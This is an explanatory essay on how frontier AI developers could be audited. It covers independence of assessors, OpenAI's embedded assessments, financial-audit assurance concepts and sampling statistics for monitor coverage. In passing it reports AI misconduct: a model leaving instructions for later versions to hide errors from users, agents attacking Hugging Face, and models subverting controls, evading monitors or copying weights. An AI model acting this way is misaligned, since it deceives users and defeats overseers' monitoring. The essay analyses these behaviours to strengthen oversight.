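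Their findings about wording bear more directly on an auditor's work. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, so they could keep their commitments while the whole industry became more dangerous. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders would find it hard to tell whether companies had kept such commitments. They also point out that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

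The researchers favour "if-then" commitments, which pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for the safeguard. The imaginary developer might write: "If a model can complete eight-hour programming tasks unaided, our monitor must catch 90 per cent of planted attempts at sabotage." An auditor can check both the model's ability and the monitor's catch rate, but these checks would not show whether 90 per cent is enough to keep the risk acceptable. The researchers want companies to justify such figures by modelling how the harm would come about.

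OpenAI and Apollo Research agreed on specific claims when they arranged an assessment in November 2026. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on later models. According to the announcement that thezvi quotes, the four claims are that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests and red teaming do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

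Evidence could refute each of these claims, unlike "appropriate to the risk". But the third is much easier to refute than to confirm. One logged attempt would refute it, while an assessor who finds no attempts has learned only about the sessions searched. The answer therefore depends heavily on which models and months the assessment covers, and Apollo's access extends only to agreed models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The same article mentions OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model released earlier in the year, began during training to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. An assessment that included this model's training would have a possible counterexample to the first claim, while one that covered only later models might not.

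### Choosing and paying the auditor

Even a precise claim is of little use if the auditor has a reason to find it true. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many organisations that assess AI are fairly small and can easily come to depend on the companies whose products they evaluate. Assessors may also hold shares in those companies, because many of them used to work for AI developers and former employees usually cannot sell their equity for some time. Others may hope for a job there later. These interests might lead an assessor to accept a weak explanation too readily, even if no fraud is involved.

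Some of the best evidence on how much such incentives matter comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat required certain plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers sent other teams to measure the same plants and found that the auditors' figures were often false. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when the true share was 59 per cent. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit.

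The researchers worked with the regulator for two years on a sample of 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under a new system. They assigned each of those plants an auditor at random instead of letting it choose one. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could no longer withhold payment or hire someone else. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, a step known as a back-check. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended partly on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks.

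Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some firms audited plants under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the old system had corrupted auditors who could do the job properly. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favourable report.

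The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks. AI audits also don't closely resemble pollution tests. A second team can check a pollution test by putting a probe in the same chimney a few weeks later and comparing the two readings, and a city may have dozens of firms that own the equipment. By contrast, few organisations could audit a frontier AI developer, each would need security clearance from the company, and some would have conflicts of interest with the developer they were randomly assigned.

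Still, parts of the Gujarat system would carry over. A second team could repeat the coverage test on the imaginary developer's monitor with a fresh sample of sessions from the usage logs, and the first team would know in advance that its work might be checked this way. Central payment would be even easier to arrange, since a few very rich companies could pay into one fund. Koivula and Tlaie describe an early case of companies paying for inspection together. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, and that association grew into the TÜV system of safety inspection. The Illinois law uses none of these measures, so the developer still picks the auditor and may pay for the audit.

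Several AI evaluators avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing fees. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and tokens (the units of text by which AI developers meter use of their models). Apollo Research bars people with a financial interest in an organisation from working on evaluations of it.

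An evaluator that refuses a fee still needs funding, so it isn't independent in every sense. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces a good part of this funding to charities associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in risks from AI. Some of the donors behind these charities have invested in AI companies, and staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. He asks how people would react if a charity funded by oil investors paid for the inspection of oil companies. He doesn't show that a donor changed any finding, and says his concern is the structure and whether the public can trust it. The direction of any influence is also unclear. A donor with shares in a developer gains from a favourable report, but many of these donors give because they think AI is dangerous, and might be more disappointed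 by a report that found nothing wrong.

Even an evaluator that takes no fee needs the company to invite it back. Random assignment of auditors dealt with this problem in Gujarat, but evaluators of AI companies have no comparable protection.

### What evaluators disclose about their conflicts

Evaluators have tried to agree on their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, with a checklist for evaluators to complete. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, founded the Forum and chairs it, according to the lab's *Governance*, so evaluators mainly wrote the rules they have to follow.

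Under AEF-1, the company under evaluation must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including shares that a competitor holds in it. Bak-Coleman's second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), identifies several gaps. The checklist contains a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the company last month can answer no, and so can someone waiting for a job offer from it. Scientific journals usually require authors to look further back. *PNAS*, for example, treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

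In one case Bak-Coleman gives, an evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. METR correctly answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures page, which suggests that METR was more open than the checklist required. A less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing the job discussions. Adding a question about employment in the past four years and any pending offers would easily close this gap. So many people in the field have worked for a developer that excluding everyone who answered yes would be impractical, but readers could take the answers into account.

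An evaluator may also have ties to a competitor of the developer it assesses, and AEF-1 does not expressly forbid one developer to control another's evaluator. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, is one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, and Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose this under AEF-1 but could continue the work. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in *The Information* cited by thezvi, and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may be perfectly honest, but readers of its findings ought to know about both Anthropic's investment and OpenAI's interest in buying it.

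### What access an assessor needs

Apollo Research has argued that outsiders should examine how a developer trained a model as well as test the finished product. In what Apollo calls a training-run assessment, the assessor examines intermediate versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used in its training, and the developer's response to any warning signs. Apollo thinks tests of the final version alone cannot settle whether a model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

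TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* includes an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety organisation. A model might do well on a test of whether it lets people shut it down because its developer trained it to pass such tests. The score would look the same without that training, and only someone who could see the training data would know the difference. For a truly independent assessment, Apollo therefore asks for the same access as an employee, including relevant data and logs that the developer might prefer to hide.

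Both leading American developers seemed to accept this in September 2026. Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by promising outside evaluators "employee-like access" at his company.

Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, no payment that depends on their findings and no other significant business with the company. They want each company to admit several organisations with different expertise, and to protect evaluators from retaliation for unflattering findings, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. They also want evaluators to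 have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, with exceptions for customers' data, and to be able to talk to employees privately.

The signatories accept redaction, but only within a time limit and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. They also want evaluators to be able to speak directly to the company's board. Many of the signatories run or work for organisations that evaluate AI and would benefit from such terms, which is a reason to check their demands against those of other professions, though most of them would be familiar to a financial auditor.

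### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

The terms of OpenAI's four agreements, which it announced on 16 November, vary a good deal.

| Assessor | What it examines | Time and people | Contact with OpenAI's staff | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Employees whom OpenAI authorises. Apollo may suggest names | Two reports, after redaction |
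| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A second study, of monitoring, is still under discussion | Unclear | Unclear | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of whether trained models deceive, manipulate or cheat | Six weeks from early December | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | A report on released models only, after redaction |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Unclear | Unclear | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

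METR has the most freedom to choose its questions. OpenAI has selected one run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. An open search like this suits problems that nobody has thought to write down as a claim. It is less useful for reassurance, because finding nothing does not confirm any particular statement. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope would be narrower than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

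Transluce has published the fullest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under those terms, its staff will work on site with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and will be able to read the models' unedited reasoning. They will also see selected internal tests, a large number of transcripts from earlier runs, and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. OpenAI pays for computing power but not for Transluce's work, and it must approve each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access, and will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That record could be one of the most useful parts of the final report, because few outsiders learn what access an assessor wanted but did not get.

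Goodfire's work seems to have a different purpose. Its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve training. ITPro reports that Goodfire will help OpenAI with "debugging and alignment", and thezvi thinks this sounds much like contract work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says outside assessment can confirm a company's claims or supplement its expertise. Both are worth doing, but a specialist who helps repair a training run would later be poorly placed to audit the repair.

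The publication rights are better than those OpenAI offered earlier in the year. METR (2026) disclosed that in June it still needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of its tests on GPT-5.6 Sol. Transluce and Apollo can now publish their own conclusions and explain how redactions or missing access weakened them. Transluce will also send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and may take disputes about access or redaction to that committee. This is close to the direct communication with the board that the Forum's signatories wanted.

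In other respects the terms fall well short of the letter. The signatories would limit redaction to a short list of specific interests, but OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact intellectual property "and other non-public information". That could cover most of the evidence, since nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. Transluce is also not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models. If it found that an unreleased model deceived its users more often than OpenAI's tests indicated, the public could not read about it, although the committee could.

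Apollo's terms are stricter about whom its assessors can talk to. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, though, as with redactions, not merely because it is unfavourable. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), Apollo must send any follow-up about confidential information through OpenAI. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. This rule would probably make an engineer who was worried about an unmonitored cluster hesitate to contact them.

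### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Critics concluded almost immediately that OpenAI had not delivered "employee-like access". One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators who investigated its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. He was one of three safety employees OpenAI later fired. According to Boise State Public Radio, he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". Korbak has a grievance against OpenAI, but he also knows from that job what the earlier evaluators needed.

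Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that an investigation is not independent if the company being investigated decides so much of what the investigators see. Its article also describes the Hugging Face investigation, in which the researchers at first had two days on site and eventually six. There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgement than human researchers. Apollo's four months should allow for more careful work. Six weeks may be short for Transluce if there are thousands of transcripts.

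The critics are right on the narrow question of the promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. An ordinary OpenAI researcher can presumably talk to colleagues without an approved list and read the company's internal messages, which none of the four assessors can do.

Besides pointing to the lack of standards, OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance for frontier models, said that assessors were getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they were checking. This argument has some merit, because an assessor checking one claim does not need every company document, and each additional person with full access increases the risk of a leak. OpenAI had also suffered several security incidents that year,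 which gave it reason to be cautious.

The point about standards is weaker. No official body has issued any, but the Forum had published AEF-1 almost a year earlier and a list of conditions for embedding evaluators two months earlier. OpenAI could have explained which of those conditions it rejected and why. The need for secrecy also does not explain why the company should choose which employees an assessor interviews, since the assessors have already accepted confidentiality terms and OpenAI can redact what they write.

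thezvi takes what seems a fair position, welcoming the agreements because no law obliged OpenAI to sign them while insisting that they do not fulfil Altman's pledge. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, in which it intends to study how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model. The terms of that second round, which the two sides have not finalised, should show whether OpenAI meant the pilots as a first step or as the limit of what it will allow.

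### What other developers have agreed

Anthropic made the pledge first, but OpenAI appears to have been the first to carry it out, according to TecnoAndroid. METR, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 model in September and, in the November assessment, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Neither exercise shows that Anthropic has given outsiders the continuing, employee-level access it promised.

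Google and Meta have accepted something more limited. Early in 2026 both took part, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, in METR's pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside AI developers. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning. The assessment covered one month, from mid-February to mid-March. The Forum's letter also cites public statements in favour of embedded evaluators by the heads of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but these were made on social media and settle none of the terms that OpenAI and its assessors had to negotiate.

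The White House accord also leaves open what is audited, by whom and with what access. Its signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An auditor would need a company's records to do this. An evaluator might receive only a model to test and a few written answers, and the company could still argue that it had kept its promise.

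## How strong a conclusion the auditor can give: lessons from financial auditing

Whatever access auditors negotiate, they will not read every record or meet everyone involved, so they have to tell readers how much confidence their work supports. Financial auditors have faced this problem since the 19th century, and AI auditors can borrow some of their standard terms for it.

### From a company's claim to an auditor's opinion

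A financial audit starts with an assertion by the company's management, for example that customers owed the company $40 million on 31 December. The auditor judges the assertion against criteria, which for accounts are published accounting rules. These rules determine, for instance, when a company must stop counting a debt that a customer will probably never pay. The auditor also decides how large an error would have to be to matter to an investor, which is called materiality. If the $40 million were wrong by $5 million, that might change an investor's decision, but an error of $10,000 would not. The auditor then tests a sample of the evidence, perhaps by asking some of the customers what they owe, and gives an opinion on the accounts as a whole. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. Under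 its standard *AS 3101*, the best possible opinion is that the accounts are fair "in all material respects".

The imaginary developer's claim that it monitors all internal use can go through the same steps. The claim already has a criterion: the monitor received every session. Materiality is harder to set, because nobody has agreed what share of unmonitored sessions would matter. Size alone is a poor guide, and even for accounts, the PCAOB's *AS 3105* requires auditors to consider the nature of an error as well as its dollar amount. A cluster with 1 per cent of the sessions could matter more than all the others if its agents can edit the monitor's code, and an auditor who ignored any gap below 5 per cent would miss it.

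Omissions can also be misstatements. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the main international standard for assurance on subjects other than historical accounts. It defines a misstatement as a difference, intentional or not, between what a company reports and what the criteria call for. If the criteria call for a list of exceptions, a developer that leaves the research cluster off the list has made a misstatement, even if every sentence it published is true.

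### Reasonable and limited assurance

The same standard defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of wrongly approving a materially false statement to "an acceptably low level", and gives a direct opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came to the auditor's attention that suggests a material misstatement. The definitions do not attach a percentage to either level. Limited assurance must still raise readers' confidence, but only by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

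An auditor giving reasonable assurance might write, "In our opinion, the monitor received at least 99 per cent of internal sessions from January to March." An auditor giving limited assurance would write, "Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that the monitor received less than 99 per cent of internal sessions." The auditor could honestly write the second statement after a few interviews and a look through the monitor's own log, which would not contain any sessions the monitor had missed. A hurried reader could easily take the two statements to mean the same thing.

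The Illinois Act requires the auditor to describe their methods, but its list of required contents does not include the level of assurance. One auditor might find "substantial compliance" after months of testing and another after a light review, and readers would have to work out the difference from the methods described.

### Four kinds of opinion

US financial auditors can give a clean opinion or depart from one in three ways. IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised)* has the same three departures, so the terms are much the same in other countries.

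| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Example for the monitoring claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The statement is fair in all material respects | "The developer's statement that it monitored all internal use from January to March is accurate in all material respects." |
| Qualified | The statement is fair except for a particular matter | "Except for sessions on one research cluster, which bypassed the monitor, the developer's statement is accurate in all material respects." |
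| Adverse | The statement as a whole is not fair | "The developer's statement is not accurate, because 12 per cent of sessions, including those of its most independent agents, bypassed the monitor." |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence for an opinion | "We do not express an opinion on the statement, because the developer did not give us its clusters' usage logs." |

The same 12 per cent gap could lead to a qualified or an adverse opinion. An auditor who thought the cluster ran only harmless experiments would probably give a qualified opinion.

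The PCAOB also requires a qualified opinion to include the word "except" or "exception", because it considers phrases such as "subject to" not clear or forceful enough. If evidence was missing, the qualification has to describe what might be wrong with the accounts, not only the limited access. An AI auditor following this rule could not write "except for our limited access to the research cluster", and would instead have to write something like "except for any unmonitored sessions that we might have found in the research cluster's logs", which gives readers a much better idea of the danger.

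Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client's own restrictions significantly limit the audit. This is stricter than the terms of OpenAI's embedded assessments, which let assessors reach conclusions despite missing access. Brundage and colleagues want to go further and have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite the PCAOB's standard as a precedent, but it doesn't quite support this, since an auditor who disclaims an opinion makes no finding against the company. Disclaiming an opinion seems the fairer default for AI developers, which often have real security reasons for refusing access, provided they cannot present a disclaimer as an audit they passed.

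### Whether a control works on paper and in practice

An auditor can check whether a control would work if everyone used it as intended, and whether it did work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) calls the first design effectiveness and the second operational effectiveness. The imaginary developer's monitor might pass a design check, since the written procedure sends every session to it. The auditor would need the usage logs to discover that one cluster had been bypassing it since January.

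Companies can do well on design and badly on operation. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit bureau that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had documented its risks and its incident procedures, but attackers exploited known vulnerabilities that it had not fixed. For AI developers, the researchers suggest looking for documented cases in which the safety framework stopped or substantially changed a release. If there are none, the models may have been safe enough, or managers may not have been using the framework.

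In the United States, section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of large listed companies to assess the company's controls over financial reporting each year, and the outside auditor to give a separate opinion on them. The opinion applies to the last day of the financial year, so a company that repairs a broken control in the autumn can still receive a clean opinion if the repaired control has run long enough to test. An AI developer could similarly connect its research cluster to the monitor in October and pass in December, even though the cluster was unmonitored for most of the year.

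SOC 2, an examination that American accountants devised for companies that handle other firms' data, comes in two types. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists each control the auditor tested, with the test and its result. Because a Type 2 report contains so much detail about the company's defences, only customers and other informed parties may read it, usually under a confidentiality agreement. A SOC 3 report, which can come from the same examination, is written for the general public. It includes management's assertion and the auditor's opinion but omits the individual tests and results.

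Suppose the auditor of the imaginary developer tests 60 serious alerts and finds that staff read one after 30 hours instead of the promised 24. The auditor considers this minor and gives an unqualified opinion. Someone with the SOC 2 report can read about the late alert and disagree, while someone with the SOC 3 report sees only the opinion.

In some ways this arrangement is better than the one in Illinois, where the company may write the public summary itself. The accounting profession set the contents of the short report in advance, and the auditor signs the opinion in both the full and the short report, so the company cannot make the public one more flattering. But the public learns nothing about the exceptions, which a redacted Illinois report could include. A company may also keep a disappointing result to itself, because no general law requires it to publish a SOC 3 report.

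Gomez and colleagues report that AI developers already obtain SOC 2 reports and similar security certifications. These usually cover things like who can log in to a system and how the company protects customers' data. A developer could have an excellent SOC 2 report and still do a very poor job of testing whether its models would help someone with biological weapons.

### What 60 clean records can show

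Auditors can rarely read every record, but a random sample allows an exact statement about the records they did not read. Suppose a fraction *p* of the sessions in a large log bypassed the monitor. The chance that a session drawn at random did not bypass it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* such sessions are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after *n* clean records, the auditor sets this chance at 5 per cent and solves for *p*:

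(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

After 60 clean records, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 4.9 per cent of sessions bypassed the monitor. If the rate were 4.9 per cent or higher, 60 clean records would turn up at most one time in 20. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, the auditor needs 299 clean records, because the chance of drawing that many at a 1 per cent rate is 0.99^299, or just under 0.05.

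| Random records, all clean | Highest plausible rate (95 per cent confidence) | Unmonitored sessions this allows in a log of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | About 49,000 |
| 299 | 1.0% | About 10,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |

The size of the log hardly affects the highest plausible rate, as long as the log is much larger than the sample. If one of the 60 sessions had bypassed the monitor, that rate would be a good deal higher, at about 7.7 per cent.

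A sample of 60 sessions would be ample to catch the imaginary developer, whose monitor missed 12 per cent of sessions. The chance of drawing only monitored sessions is 0.88^60, or about 1 in 2,100. This holds only if the auditor draws at random from every cluster's usage log. If the company instead hands over 60 sessions from its standard coding tools, the monitor will have received all of them, and a larger sample from those tools would not reveal the gap. Even an honest engineer asked for some recent sessions might take them from the monitor's own log, which contains only sessions that the monitor received.

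Random sampling also works badly for rare events. Suppose an agent tried to copy the model's weights in five of a million sessions. A random sample of 299 sessions would have about a 1 in 670 chance of including at least one of the five. The auditor would have to read about 45 per cent of the log to raise that chance to 95 per cent. A financial auditor can often ignore five small errors in a million transactions, but one successful theft of the weights could be a disaster.

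If the failure is deliberate, the records may be misleading. An engineer could hide a session by deleting its entry, and an agent could make its actions look routine. The auditor then has to look for signs of concealment, such as periods when logging stopped or computing bills too large for the recorded sessions. These searches can find failures that a random sample would miss, but if they find nothing, the auditor still cannot set an upper limit on how much was hidden.

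Planting test attacks helps with part of this problem. If the monitor catches all 29 planted attacks, the same arithmetic supports a catch rate of at least 90 per cent. But that figure applies only to the kinds of attack the auditor invented, and real agents may try others.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for AI audits, in which the auditor's trust in the company is central. At each higher level, the auditor has more time and access and relies less on the company's word.

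| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, unredacted safety arguments, and interviews across departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
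| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, training data and safety-related messages, with authority to examine anything | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, inspections of hardware, surprise visits, and several independent teams | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied encryption |

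An AAL-1 auditor would probably miss the imaginary developer's unmonitored cluster, because the auditor would have only the company's written statements. An AAL-2 auditor who compared the records of computing use with the monitor's log would have a good chance of finding the cluster, but might not find a training run that the company left out of those records. An AAL-3 auditor should detect most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases where even a determined, well-funded cheat must not succeed, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an AI agreement.

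Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. As an illustration, they suggest that the most advanced could include any company that had, within the past year, released a system no more than three months behind the best. Writing in January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, though they were unsure of both dates.

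Their cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. These figures weaken the objection that audits are too expensive. A $1 million audit would cost about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue even for a developer just above Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold.

The recommended levels are modest by the standards of financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit in some other fields, and that audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 are less likely to detect fraud than to detect honest mistakes. Under the PCAOB's model report, a financial auditor gives reasonable assurance that accounts are free of material misstatement, "whether due to error or fraud". An AI company could receive a moderate-assurance report after deceiving its auditor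 in a way that a financial auditor is supposed to look for.

Another difficulty is that each level combines time, access and assumptions, and an audit does not always fit the same level on all three. Transluce's staff will spend only six weeks at OpenAI, which is typical of AAL-1, but will read the company's written safety arguments, as an AAL-2 auditor would. Stating the three separately would be more informative than giving such an assessment a single number.

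AI audits also go out of date faster than financial audits. Accounts for 2026 will still describe 2026 in ten years, but a test of a model in March may reveal little about the version the company runs in June. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when one of them changes materially. They admit that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as material.

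### Auditors on the company's own staff

Many large companies also have internal auditors, who check the company's controls throughout the year and report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. Gomez and colleagues propose internal auditing for AI developers. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice have a reason to consider it, because they must assign either employees or outsiders to assure the board that they manage systemic risks adequately.

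In the proposal, internal auditors would examine the models, the technical systems around them, and how the company makes decisions. At the imaginary developer, they might test whether the monitor detects sabotage, whether every cluster sends its sessions to the monitor, and whether anyone with authority approved the exception. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about models to go out of date fastest, as users discover new ways around the safeguards. Decision-making changes more slowly and is cheaper to audit, but a company could get a clean result from an audit of its decision-making alone even if its technical safeguards do not work.

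The researchers prefer a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive on the company's staff brings in outside specialists and the most sensitive material can stay with employees. They treat a yearly audit as the baseline but doubt that it is enough. Leading developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a yearly finding could be three models old before anyone repeats the test. The researchers suggest adding quick reviews after an incident or a sudden change, which would last six to eight weeks and give only limited assurance.

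This is a proposal that Gomez and colleagues drew from auditing standards and practice in other industries. Their ratings of cost and disruption are their own judgements, not measurements from an AI company. Brundage and colleagues also argue that internal audit alone is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. They must be right, because internal auditors would be employees and would probably own shares in the company. But internal auditors could make an outside audit much better, because they would know about clusters that an outsider might never hear of, and their old reports would show what the board had already been told and whether it had acted.

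### Where the comparison with accounting fails

Financial auditors have settled criteria for judging accounts, but according to Brundage and colleagues, no set of criteria for auditing frontier AI is universally accepted or detailed enough. This lack of criteria matters less for a narrow factual claim, such as the one about monitoring, than for an opinion that a model is "safe in all material respects". Such an opinion would have no settled meaning, so two competent auditors with the same evidence might reasonably disagree about it.

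Financial auditors already assess claims about the future. A company that is being sued, for example, has to estimate what it may have to pay. The PCAOB expects the auditor to judge whether the evidence supports management's analysis, not to predict the verdict. The auditor of a risk report could similarly say whether the evidence supports the developer's argument that its models pose little risk, without guaranteeing that they do. This would be useful, but harder than auditing accounts, because lawyers can compare a new lawsuit with many past cases, whereas no developer has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of one.

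Accountants also belong to a supervised profession. The IAASB lets non-accountants follow *ISAE 3000* only if they are subject to ethics and quality-control rules at least as demanding as the profession's own. An AI safety group that adopted the phrase "reasonable assurance" without such rules would be claiming a reliability that nobody had checked. Brundage and colleagues want governments to set up a body like the PCAOB for AI. It would write standards, accredit auditors and inspect their work, for example by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could also fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation.

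### How often supervised audits fail

Even with settled rules and an inspector, financial auditors often do inadequate work. Every year the PCAOB re-examines a selection of audits and records those in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for the six largest firms.

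| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Smaller firms tend to do worse than the four largest. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found such deficiencies in 46 per cent of audits in 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), and in 39 per cent in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reported that eight mid-sized firms had problems in about half of their inspected audits in 2024. Audits of brokerage firms were worse still, with faults in 66 per cent of those inspectors selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of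 Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The sample was 103 audits by 61 firms, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026).

These rates measure deficient audits, and the PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency in an audit does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts are materially wrong. An auditor can reach the right answer without enough evidence. Inspectors also choose most of the audits they review because those audits look risky, so the rates probably overstate the share of deficient audits overall. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* adds that results may not be comparable between firms or years. The Center represents the audit industry and has an interest in playing the figures down, but it is right that the selection is not random.

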